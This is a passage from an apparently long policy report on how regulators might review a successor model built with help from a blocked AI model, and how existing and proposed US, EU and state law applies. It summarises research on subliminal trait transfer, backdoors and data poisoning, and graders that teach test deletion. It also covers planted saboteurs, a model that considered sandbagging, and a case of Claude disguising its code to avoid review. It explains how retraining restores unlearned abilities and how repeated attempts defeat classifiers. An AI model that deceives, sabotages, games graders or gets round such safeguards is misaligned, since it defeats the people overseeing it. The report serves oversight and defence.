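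*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception, a deliberate attack that can pass traits between different models.

### When hidden traits do not pass

Even with a shared base model, subliminal learning is fragile. Most of the experiments on openly available models used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. When Nief and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA.

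How often an inherited trait appears can also depend on the text around the question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using the best add-on size, it mentioned them in 50.4%. When the researchers left out the standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen, the figure was only 12.9%.

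Because the trait appears mainly with the instruction used in training, it is less likely to appear in practice but easier to miss in a test. An evaluator who left out that instruction would have found little wrong with the student, while customers who kept it would have seen the trait in half of the answers. B's developer should therefore tell evaluators which instructions it used in training.

Some traits didn't pass at all. Blank and colleagues tried to make a Qwen model prefer each of sixteen animals by shifting its internal activity directly. This failed for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and student models didn't pick up those four preferences from numbers either. Someone with access to A's weights could use the same method to estimate which of A's faults are likely to pass to a copy.

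The trait that passes to a successor may also differ slightly from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers thirty different favourite colours and found that students could pick up a similar colour more strongly than the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. A narrow test for A's known fault could therefore miss a similar fault in B.

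Developers can reduce the risk, but paraphrasing the teacher's data isn't a reliable way to do it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students often still picked up the trait after researchers tried this. A modified training method, which the paper calls liminal training, worked better and kept much of what the student was supposed to learn.

Checking the data before training can fail for other reasons. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean data. A reviewer who has read the data A wrote therefore still needs to test B before clearing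 it. In both studies the researchers set out to cause harm, so neither shows how often A would produce such data by accident.

### How a grader's errors become habits

A grader can pass on a fault in a more ordinary way, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the grader rewards. Suppose A has to judge whether B has fixed a bug, but gives full marks whenever the program passes its tests. B sometimes deletes a failing test, gets full marks and so does it more often. After a hundred thousand tasks, B deletes tests habitually. A may never have deleted a test itself, so a regulator who tested A for cheating might have found nothing.

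The habit can also spread beyond the original error. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how Anthropic researchers taught a model about errors in the models that developers use as graders, then rewarded it for exploiting some of those errors. The model then exploited others that had never earned it a reward. It had apparently learned to do whatever it believed graders would score highly. B wouldn't normally get a list of A's errors, so this experiment may exaggerate the problem.

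A grader might even give wrong marks on purpose. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes failures by leading models in test scenarios where they worked as autonomous agents. One failure was mislabelling data for AI monitoring.

An independent evaluation would probably catch B deleting tests, since anyone who looks at the code can see it. But if A also graded B's final evaluation, A would make the same mistake again. The evaluator should have a person or an unrelated model recheck a sample of A's grades. This shows which errors B had a chance to learn from, but the evaluator has to know that A did the grading.

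In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a grader can also pass on a preference unrelated to the work. They had small student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. A grader model with a favourite animal scored each list, and the student learned only from the scores. They compared each student with another whose grader had a different favourite. The student's preference moved toward its own grader's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, grader, type of list and pair of animals.

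The shifts were small, typically changing the relative odds of the two animals by about 7%. The student named a different animal in only two of the twelve combinations where Kim and Choi checked, and even those changes may be due to chance.

They repeated the test with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The students' preferences moved in seven of twelve combinations, and in four of those the change also appeared in their answers. But in two of the seven, the preference had moved away from the judge's by the end of training.

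Transfer again depended on the base model. Kim and Choi detected none from judges built on a different model, even a larger one in the student's own family. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that when judges chose between pairs of the student's answers, a judge with a built-in preference passed it on, but a neutral model that was only instructed to prefer something had no significant effect. If B started from random weights, A's ordinary grading mistakes therefore look like a much bigger risk than any hidden preference in its scores.

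### From small models to frontier models

Many of the students in these experiments had 1 billion to 8 billion weights, while the K2 flagship has 375 billion. Larger models aren't necessarily safer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning* found that the average effect in the experiments with numbers grew with size among Qwen models. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from bad data more readily.

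Differences in training method make the comparison harder. A main training run changes all of a model's weights, and subliminal learning disappeared in small models trained this way. But Nief and colleagues note that Cloud and co-authors got their most consistent results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains a model, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect in large models also depends on training a small add-on instead of all the weights.

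Repairs can carry over to larger models too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging for developers who want A to help make B safer, but the K2 flagship is almost 50 times larger than a model with 8 billion weights.

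Bad grades and openly harmful data will probably affect frontier models much as they affect small ones, because developers train both kinds of model to produce rewarded outputs and imitate text. The evidence on hidden traits is too limited to support the same conclusion. It justifies extra tests on successors that share A's base model, but it is a weak reason to hold back every model trained on A's text.

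### Whether an audit would find the fault

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They prepared three models that would sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

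Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so this was an easy version of the problem. The result suggests that an audit of B alone would catch an obvious fault, whichever model it came from.

Subtler faults can survive both testing and safety training. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR thought the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. In January 2024, Anthropic found that models deliberately trained to deceive could stay deceptive through safety training. Three months later, it reported that a simple check of a model's internal activity could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

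Newer tools also look inside the model or ask it about itself. In April 2026, Anthropic described add-ons that train a model to report behaviour it learned during fine-tuning, and said they work even on models with very different training. Such tools require access to B's weights, so evaluators could not use them if a regulator gave evaluators only the access a customer has.

Researchers who plant a fault also know what it is, so they can tell whether the auditor found it. Nobody knows whether B has inherited a fault at all. A's history can narrow the search. If A graded only B's coding answers, auditors can spend most of their time on coding and use a different grader.

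The developer could also test for inheritance directly, by adapting the trial that measures how much computing power A's data and grades save. It would train two copies of an early checkpoint of B, one with A's help and one with an unrestricted model's help. Evaluators would then compare how the copies behave when given the same instructions as in training. A difference would not prove that A was at fault, since the other model might have caused it, but it would show where to look. The developer can run this test only if it has kept records of which data and grades came from A.

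## How to review a successor once the triggering capability is removed

A developer that wants approval for Model B may say it has removed the ability that got Model A blocked. If officials blocked A for its skill at cyberattack and B can't hack, the main reason to hold B back seems to be gone. But developers can mean several things by "removed", and in most of these senses the ability is still in the model's weights.

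### What "removed" can mean

The developer can filter the training data so that B never learns the skill. It can let B learn the skill and then train it away, which researchers call unlearning. It can also train B to refuse certain requests, block those requests with a safeguard classifier before they reach B, or route them to a weaker model.

| What the developer does | Do B's weights still hold the ability? | Can staff still use it? |
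|---|---|---|
| Filters the training data | Mostly not, though B may work some of it out from other texts | Only by retraining B or giving it the missing texts |
| Uses unlearning | Usually, in a hidden form | Yes, after brief retraining |
| Trains B to refuse | Yes | Yes, with a version that lacks the refusal training |
| Adds a safeguard classifier | Yes | Yes, by running B without the classifier |
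| Routes requests to a weaker model | Yes | Yes, by sending them straight to B |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 does about as well on cyber tests as the older Opus 4.8, because its classifiers route those requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the same weights without those safeguards and scores far higher than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits. A test of Fable 5 therefore measures what the public can do with it, but not what an employee or a thief could do with the weights. The later pairs work the same way, including the two models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

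A good classifier may be enough if the block covers only public release, but not if it covers internal use, because staff can run the model without the classifier.

A developer can also loosen a classifier later without changing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow and retrained it. That may well have been the right decision, but a reviewer who had relied on the June classifier to clear Fable 5 would have needed to review it again.

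### How durable filtering and unlearning are

The best evidence for filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training run. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

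The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, whereas other researchers had usually undone safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

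Filtering has a different weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt. An agent with web search could look up what its developer had filtered out, and staff could keep the missing documents in a database for B to read. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped models from using the passage. But no combination of defences held when the team both retrained a model and gave it the passage.

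*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a way to make filtering more durable, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then retrained each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table gives the results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion weights.

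| Method | Retraining needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering out individual words and word pieces | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 |
| Filtering out documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 |
| Filtering out documents and suppressing the knowledge during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4 |

Suppression during training worked much better than unlearning afterward, and its advantage grew with model size. In the smallest models, it required only three times as much retraining as filtering. But 2 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

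Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in one study and failed after 100,000 in the other, but the two studies define recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text, which a model can probably improve at quickly by picking up vocabulary and style. So if a developer reports that B "resists retraining", a reviewer should ask what would have counted as failure.

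Unlearning is much easier to reverse. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with one popular unlearning method. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method that makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field. After the model was trained further on 400 ordinary examples, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the unlearning suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

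These experiments used small models and mostly tested factual knowledge, but they are still good reason to treat an "unlearned" ability as one B has, unless the developer can show otherwise.

### Why skill at AI research is harder to remove

Dangerous knowledge about pathogens is concentrated in a small share of texts. In O'Brien and colleagues' main training data, more than 90% of documents contained too few suspicious terms to need a second look. Skill at AI research is not concentrated in this way. A model that speeds up the building of its successor does so by writing programs, finding bugs, doing statistics and deciding what to try next, and it learns these skills from ordinary code and mathematics.

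A developer could filter every paper on machine learning out of B's training data. B would then not know which training methods work best, but it could still program and run experiments, and staff could give it the papers to read.

The closest experiments concern neighbouring skills. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests whether models can rediscover algorithms that researchers have made them forget. As one precaution, the researchers blocked four models from using words and word pieces that appear in the algorithms' names. Even this restriction reduced average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on a coding test and 6 points on a mathematics competition, presumably because the models needed some of the same words for ordinary reasoning.

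Some evidence suggests, however, that related skills can be partly separated. *Reveal and Release* (2025) cites earlier work showing that coding and mathematics activate overlapping parts of a model, yet it reports removing nearly all of a model's coding ability while preserving its ability to solve school-level maths problems. But this method removed coding as a whole, and few customers would want a model that can't program. To remove only the ability to do AI research, a developer would have to separate the code that trains a language model from the code that runs a weather forecast, and much of that code is the same.

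Skill at cyberattacks falls between the two. It involves specific techniques that a filter could catch, but a model that is good at reading code and fixing its flaws will also be fairly good at finding flaws to attack. For AI research, restricting how people use the skill is more realistic than trying to remove it.

### Anthropic's limits on help with building models

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models, including software for preparing pre-training data, systems for spreading training over many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

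Users could not see the first version of these limits. According to the original system card, which Willison quotes, Fable 5 would keep answering but be less useful. Anthropic would do this by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of extra weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

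After researchers protested, Anthropic kept the limits but stopped hiding them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's apology and explanation. Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card. Flagged requests in its apps now go openly to Opus 4.8, and programmers who call the model directly get a refusal with a reason.

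The limits were still in place in late November. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, lists "frontier_llm" as a category of request that Anthropic's classifiers may decline, and warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger that classifier. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model. It charges for refused requests in this category to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the classifier.

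These limits would not satisfy a regulator who had blocked a model for its skill at AI research, because they apply to customers, and the people most likely to use the model to build its successor work for Anthropic. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers.

Under the hidden version, an evaluator who tested Fable 5 through the public service and got poor answers could not have known whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic was limiting it. Reviewers therefore need access to the model with all limits removed.

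### Stating the trigger and testing for it

A review of B could go through six steps:

1. State exactly which ability caused the block.
2. Test B for it, with serious effort to bring it out.
3. Retrain B briefly and see whether the ability returns.
4. List what A contributed to B.
5. Test B for other risks.
6. Set conditions for B's use and a date when they expire.

The wording of the trigger can determine whether a successor passes review. The June block followed a report that Fable 5 would find software flaws for users who bypassed its safeguards. By September, Anthropic was letting every user search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, a stronger model, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 would have failed if a reviewer had recorded the trigger as "finds software flaws", but might have passed if the trigger was "lets a person with no security training attack up-to-date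 software". A useful statement of the trigger gives the task, the user's skill, the tools and time available, and how often the model has to succeed.

Evaluators then try to get B to show the triggering capability. They need a version of B without refusal training or classifiers, and the best available software tools. Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" version in many of its biology tests of Mythos 5, but found that even this version considered refusing or deliberately doing badly on a small share of the tasks.

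A model's usefulness also depends on who is using it, which a quiz given to the model alone would not reveal. In the chemistry tests, Mythos 5 was more useful to people who knew more and put more effort into drawing out its abilities. In another exercise, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models and asked them to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist.

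Quizzes can also overstate ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-choice test of dangerous biology. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose evaluators give B 300 independent tasks and it fails them all. If B's true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any number of tests *n* without a success, the upper limit is:

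1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests. If B succeeded once in 300 tests, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

This works only if the tests are independent. If the evaluators wrote 30 tasks and ran each one ten times, B might fail all ten runs of a task for the same reason. In the worst case they have only 30 independent tests, and the limit is nearly 10%. The result also applies only to tasks like those in the test, and only if B was trying.

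Even a rate below 1% may not be low enough. If attackers made 100,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% would give them 500 successes. For a very serious harm, a reviewer should set the acceptable rate first and work out the number of tests from that.

Similar arithmetic shows that repeated attempts can get past a strong classifier. The one that ended the June block stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts, someone who makes 500 independent attempts can expect about five to succeed and has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one success is about even after 69 attempts.

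Real attempts aren't independent either. Repeating one blocked request may never work, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more than 1% of the time. A developer can limit the number of attempts by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests. A reviewer should therefore ask what share of attempts the classifier stops and how many a person can make before the developer notices.

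### Retraining B to see whether the ability returns

A model can fail every test and still retain the ability in a form that brief retraining would restore. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method that Deeb and Roger used in 2024, which evaluators can use to check for this. They split the facts that unlearning was meant to remove into two groups, retrain the model on one group and test it on the other. If the model can now produce facts from the second group, it must have retained them all along. With leading unlearning methods, the recovery rate was above 88%.

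For a skill such as cyberattack, evaluators could retrain B on some kinds of attack and test it on others. The result is harder to interpret, because learning one kind of attack also improves skill at others. To compare, they could give the same retraining to an older model known to lack the skill. If B improves much faster than the older model, it probably still had most of the ability.

The reviewer should retrain B as much as a likely attacker could. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which a small research group could manage. If B's developer plans to publish the weights, anyone could do that much retraining. If the weights stay on the company's servers, the main risks are staff, thieves and customers who pay to fine-tune the model. The reviewer could then accept a less durable removal, as long as the developer protects the weights and doesn't offer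 fine-tuning.

### Checking what A contributed

The reviewer next needs a list of the code, data, grades and research decisions that A supplied to B. Server logs are a better source than A's own account. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

A list shows what A did, but not whether anybody understood it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing people's understanding. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a new training method or dataset, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. The proposal partly responds to evidence that review is falling behind. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has risen while human reviewers write fewer comments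 per line.

The process has six stages. The auditors first learn how the company works, then monitor its research and choose what to audit. They study the chosen work without telling the people responsible, then call them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

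The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the staff can appeal. After a failure, the company must pause the release or internal use of anything that depends on the work until someone understands it. After repeated failures, a team could lose its authority to release models, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. The last stage is a wider review of what the audits have found. Individual staff should face no penalty, since they might otherwise hide what they don't know.

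Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, a company needs 17 random audits for a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it needs 90. This many audits can show that a company is losing control of its own research, but they are much less useful for finding one act of sabotage. If A corrupted a single contribution out of 1,000, 90 random audits would have only a 9% chance of including it. A reviewer of B should therefore choose audits deliberately, starting with A's filters and graders, because their mistakes can affect what B learns.

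The auditors are supposed to judge what staff understood when they approved the work, but a review that begins after a block may come months later, when staff have had time to study the work or have left. The audits would therefore work better as a routine part of development. They also test only people's understanding, and a team could understand A's code well and still miss a fault in it. No team could understand every line of a trillion tokens of training data.

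### Other risks

B may be dangerous in ways unrelated to the trigger. It might be poor at cyberattacks but better than A at biology, so evaluators should also run the ordinary tests for a new frontier model. They should use the list of A's contributions to decide where to check for inherited faults.

Removing an ability can also remove safe knowledge close to the forbidden topic. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that researchers usually check for damage with questions on distant subjects. A model can therefore lose a lot of this nearby knowledge while its general scores stay high. If B has unlearned how to attack software, evaluators should check whether it can still recognise an attack or fix a weak password system. Otherwise the developer may have made B less useful to defenders without noticing, while an attacker with the weights could restore the offensive skill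 in an afternoon.

Attempts to mislead a model can also backfire. When O'Brien and colleagues added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, it did little to prevent the models from learning the truth later, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests.

### Conditions, expiry and later versions

The reviewer can then clear B, refuse it, or allow some uses and forbid others. The conditions should depend on how the developer removed the ability. If B never learned the ability and brief retraining doesn't produce it, B may need no special conditions. If only a classifier blocks the ability, the developer should have to keep the classifier running, report any change that loosens it, secure the weights, and record which staff use B without it.

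Any restriction on B needs to expire on a set date unless the reviewer renews it for a stated reason. A clearance should expire too, because better software tools could reveal an ability that the first tests missed. A six-month term would match the interval at which Anthropic proposes to publish risk reports. The reviewer should reopen the review sooner after events such as further training of B or the discovery of a new way around its safeguards.

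A full review of every small update would be wasteful, and two existing schemes offer ways to avoid it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which must itself have an acceptable level of risk. For each kind of risk, the developer has to show that:

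- the new model does no better than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- there is no materially different way in which it might cause the harm
- no known difference in its design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards would raise the risk.

The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation for that risk. This route would suit a small update to B after B had passed a full review, but not B's first review with A as the comparison, because a block on A is a good reason to doubt that A's risk is acceptable. The quick benchmarks would also miss a hidden ability that returns after retraining.

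The other scheme comes from US medical device regulation. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a device along with the device itself. For software that uses AI, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA agrees to this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though any change outside the plan may need one.

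B's developer could agree on a similar plan with the reviewer. The developer might be free to retrain a classifier as long as the new version still stopped a fixed set of attacks, or to fine-tune B for customer service as long as B still failed the 300 tasks. A new pre-training run or more training on security problems would fall outside the plan. Such a plan could cover updates like Anthropic's August change to the biology classifier in advance. However, the medical scheme works partly because a device has a narrow purpose, and the effects of a small change to a general model are much harder to predict.

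### The two variants of Model B

In the first variant, the government blocked A because it was skilled at cyberattacks. Suppose the reviewer defines the triggering capability as producing a working attack on up-to-date software with little expert help. B's developer filtered attack code out of the training data and added a classifier. Security experts test B without the classifier, and it fails all 300 tasks. They then retrain it for a day on half of a list of attack techniques and test it on the other half.

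If B still fails, or improves no faster than a comparison model that never had the skill, the filter has probably worked. The reviewer would check any security exercises that A wrote or graded, run the other tests and clear B with few conditions. But if B's success rate rises from zero to 30% while the comparison model's reaches 4%, B almost certainly already had the ability. The reviewer should treat it like Fable 5. The developer could sell B with a strong classifier, but could not publish its weights or let customers fine-tune it, and would have to control which staff used it without the classifier.

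In the second variant, where the government blocked A for its skill at AI research, the 300 tasks are much less useful because any good general model will succeed at some research tasks. The reviewer has to measure how much B helps. A randomised trial could compare B with the best unrestricted model on real development work. The reviewer might set the trigger at a cut of more than 8% in the length of the development cycle, since a 14-day wait adds 8% to a six-month cycle.

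If B exceeds that limit, it has the triggering capability itself, and the regulator can restrict it without relying on its ancestry. The conditions would have to cover B's use inside the company, for example by barring research teams from using B to build its successor and having embedded evaluators check the logs. A classifier for customers would not help with this. If B falls below the limit, the developer may still have finished it early because of A. A delay can cancel that advantage, and comprehension audits can show whether staff understand the parts that A designed.

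Conditions on B should expire sooner in this variant, perhaps after 90 days. As unrestricted models improve, B's advantage over them shrinks, and a restriction that once slowed the development loop by weeks may soon slow it by only a few days.

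## What existing and proposed law can reach

No major AI law now in force in the United States or the European Union treats a restriction on one model as a reason to review another. Several do cover a company's internal use of its models, or treat a modified model as a continuation of the original. A bill before the US House would automatically extend an emergency order against Model A to some of its successors.

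### European and state law

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a general-purpose model begin when its developer places it on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, so it seems not to cover a model used only to build other models. But according to the preamble, the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", should always be subject to the relevant duties. In a memorandum on internal deployment, Pistillo sets out several readings under which the Act would cover in-house models, and weighs them against the research exemptions.

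The Act is clearer about later versions. Guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 treat a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. An outside company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Model B, with its new weights, would count as a new model, and its developer would have separate duties for it once it went on sale. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but withdrawing A would not affect B.

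Developers must publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission's template for it includes a question about which models generated any synthetic data. A regulator could learn from the summary that A had written some of B's training text, but not that A had graded B's answers or written B's code.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, treats internal use separately from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to others. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months. A developer must publish a new report before releasing a substantially modified model. The state can fine a developer for breaking these rules but can't block a model, so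 there is no block that could extend to the models it helps build.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. California's definition depends on the computing power used in training and does not mention distillation, so New York's clause appears to have been dropped. Even if kept, the clause would not have linked B to a block on A, because it only put distilled models under the same rules as other large models. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

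Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar to both and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit might reveal A's role in building B, but an auditor can't block B's release.

California came closer to a rule covering copies in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included exact copies of a covered model, copies with light fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model or its derivative, or using either for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have needed to be able to shut down the model and every derivative they controlled. Because all of these derivatives were copies, the definition would not have covered B even if A had written most of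 B's training data.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could limit the order to certain people or purposes, for example by barring the developer from using the model in AI research while letting customers keep using it.

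By default, such an order also applies to any model made by modifying A's weights, for example by fine-tuning A or merging it with another model. It applies as well to any model "developed after service of the order" that is trained "in substantial part" on A's outputs, weights or internal representations. The Secretary can narrow either default in the order or name further models. These defaults come closer to extended review than any of the proposals from advocacy groups and researchers, but they restrict the successor immediately instead of sending it for review.

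| Model | Would an order against A apply by default? |
|---|---|
| A, slightly retrained and renamed | Yes |
| A model the same company distils from A after the order | Yes |
| A model the same company distilled from A before the order | Probably not, unless it shares A's weights |
| B, half-trained on the day of the order, partly on A's data and grades | Unclear |
| A new model for which A supplied only code and research ideas | No |
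| Another company's model distilled from A | The wording covers the model, but the order doesn't bind the company unless it knowingly works with A's developer |

It is unclear whether the order would apply to B, for two reasons. The first is that "developed after" is ambiguous. If it refers to when a model is finished, the order could apply to B. If it refers to when work began, the order would not apply to B, and a developer that expected an order would have a reason to start its next training run early. Saving A's outputs in advance would not exempt a later model, because the bill's date applies to the new model, not to the outputs it learns from.

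The second is the phrase "in substantial part". Other models' reasoning made up roughly 7% of the K2 flagship's training tokens. A lawyer could call that share small, but an engineer might answer that the flagship learned much of its mathematics from it. It is also unclear whether a model that A has graded is "trained on" A's outputs. A produces the grades, and reinforcement learning adjusts the new model's weights to earn higher ones, so it is reasonable to read the phrase as covering grading. But the drafters seem to have had distillation in mind.

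If B learned from A, and a third model, C, learned only from B, the order would not apply to C unless the Secretary added B or C by name. This limit avoids the endless chain that critics of the contribution rule object to, but it would also let a developer pass A's skills through an intermediate model.

B's developer could apply to have the order lifted for B alone. The Secretary would have to decide within 14 days, and would have to lift it if using B would not present an imminent catastrophic risk. In practice, this application would serve as the review of B, and 14 days is very short compared with the eleven weeks METR took to assess Anthropic. The bill leaves open who would bear the burden of proof on the application, although the Secretary bears it in a hearing on whether the original order was justified.

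The time limits on these orders cause another problem. A first, provisional order can last 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after finding again that the risk exists. Since B is under the order only because of A, repairing A could release B from the order even if B's own faults remain, as under a developer bar.

The bill is better suited to blocking a model for its cyberattack skill than for its AI research skill. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. AI research is not on that list. To restrict A for its research skill, the Secretary would have to show that its work was about to lead to one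 of the listed harms, and that evidence would probably concern B.

The routine duties in the FRONTIER Act resemble California's. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess those risks at least twice a year. Every frontier developer would have to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including any in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. If A had tampered with B's training, officials might learn of it through such a report. But developers would not have to record which models helped build which, and without those records it would be hard to decide what "substantial part" means in a given case.

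The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers, including any requirement to get approval before releasing a model if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not fill the gap with its own extended review.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five co-sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It came out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment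 language to FRONTIER Act*). But by September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

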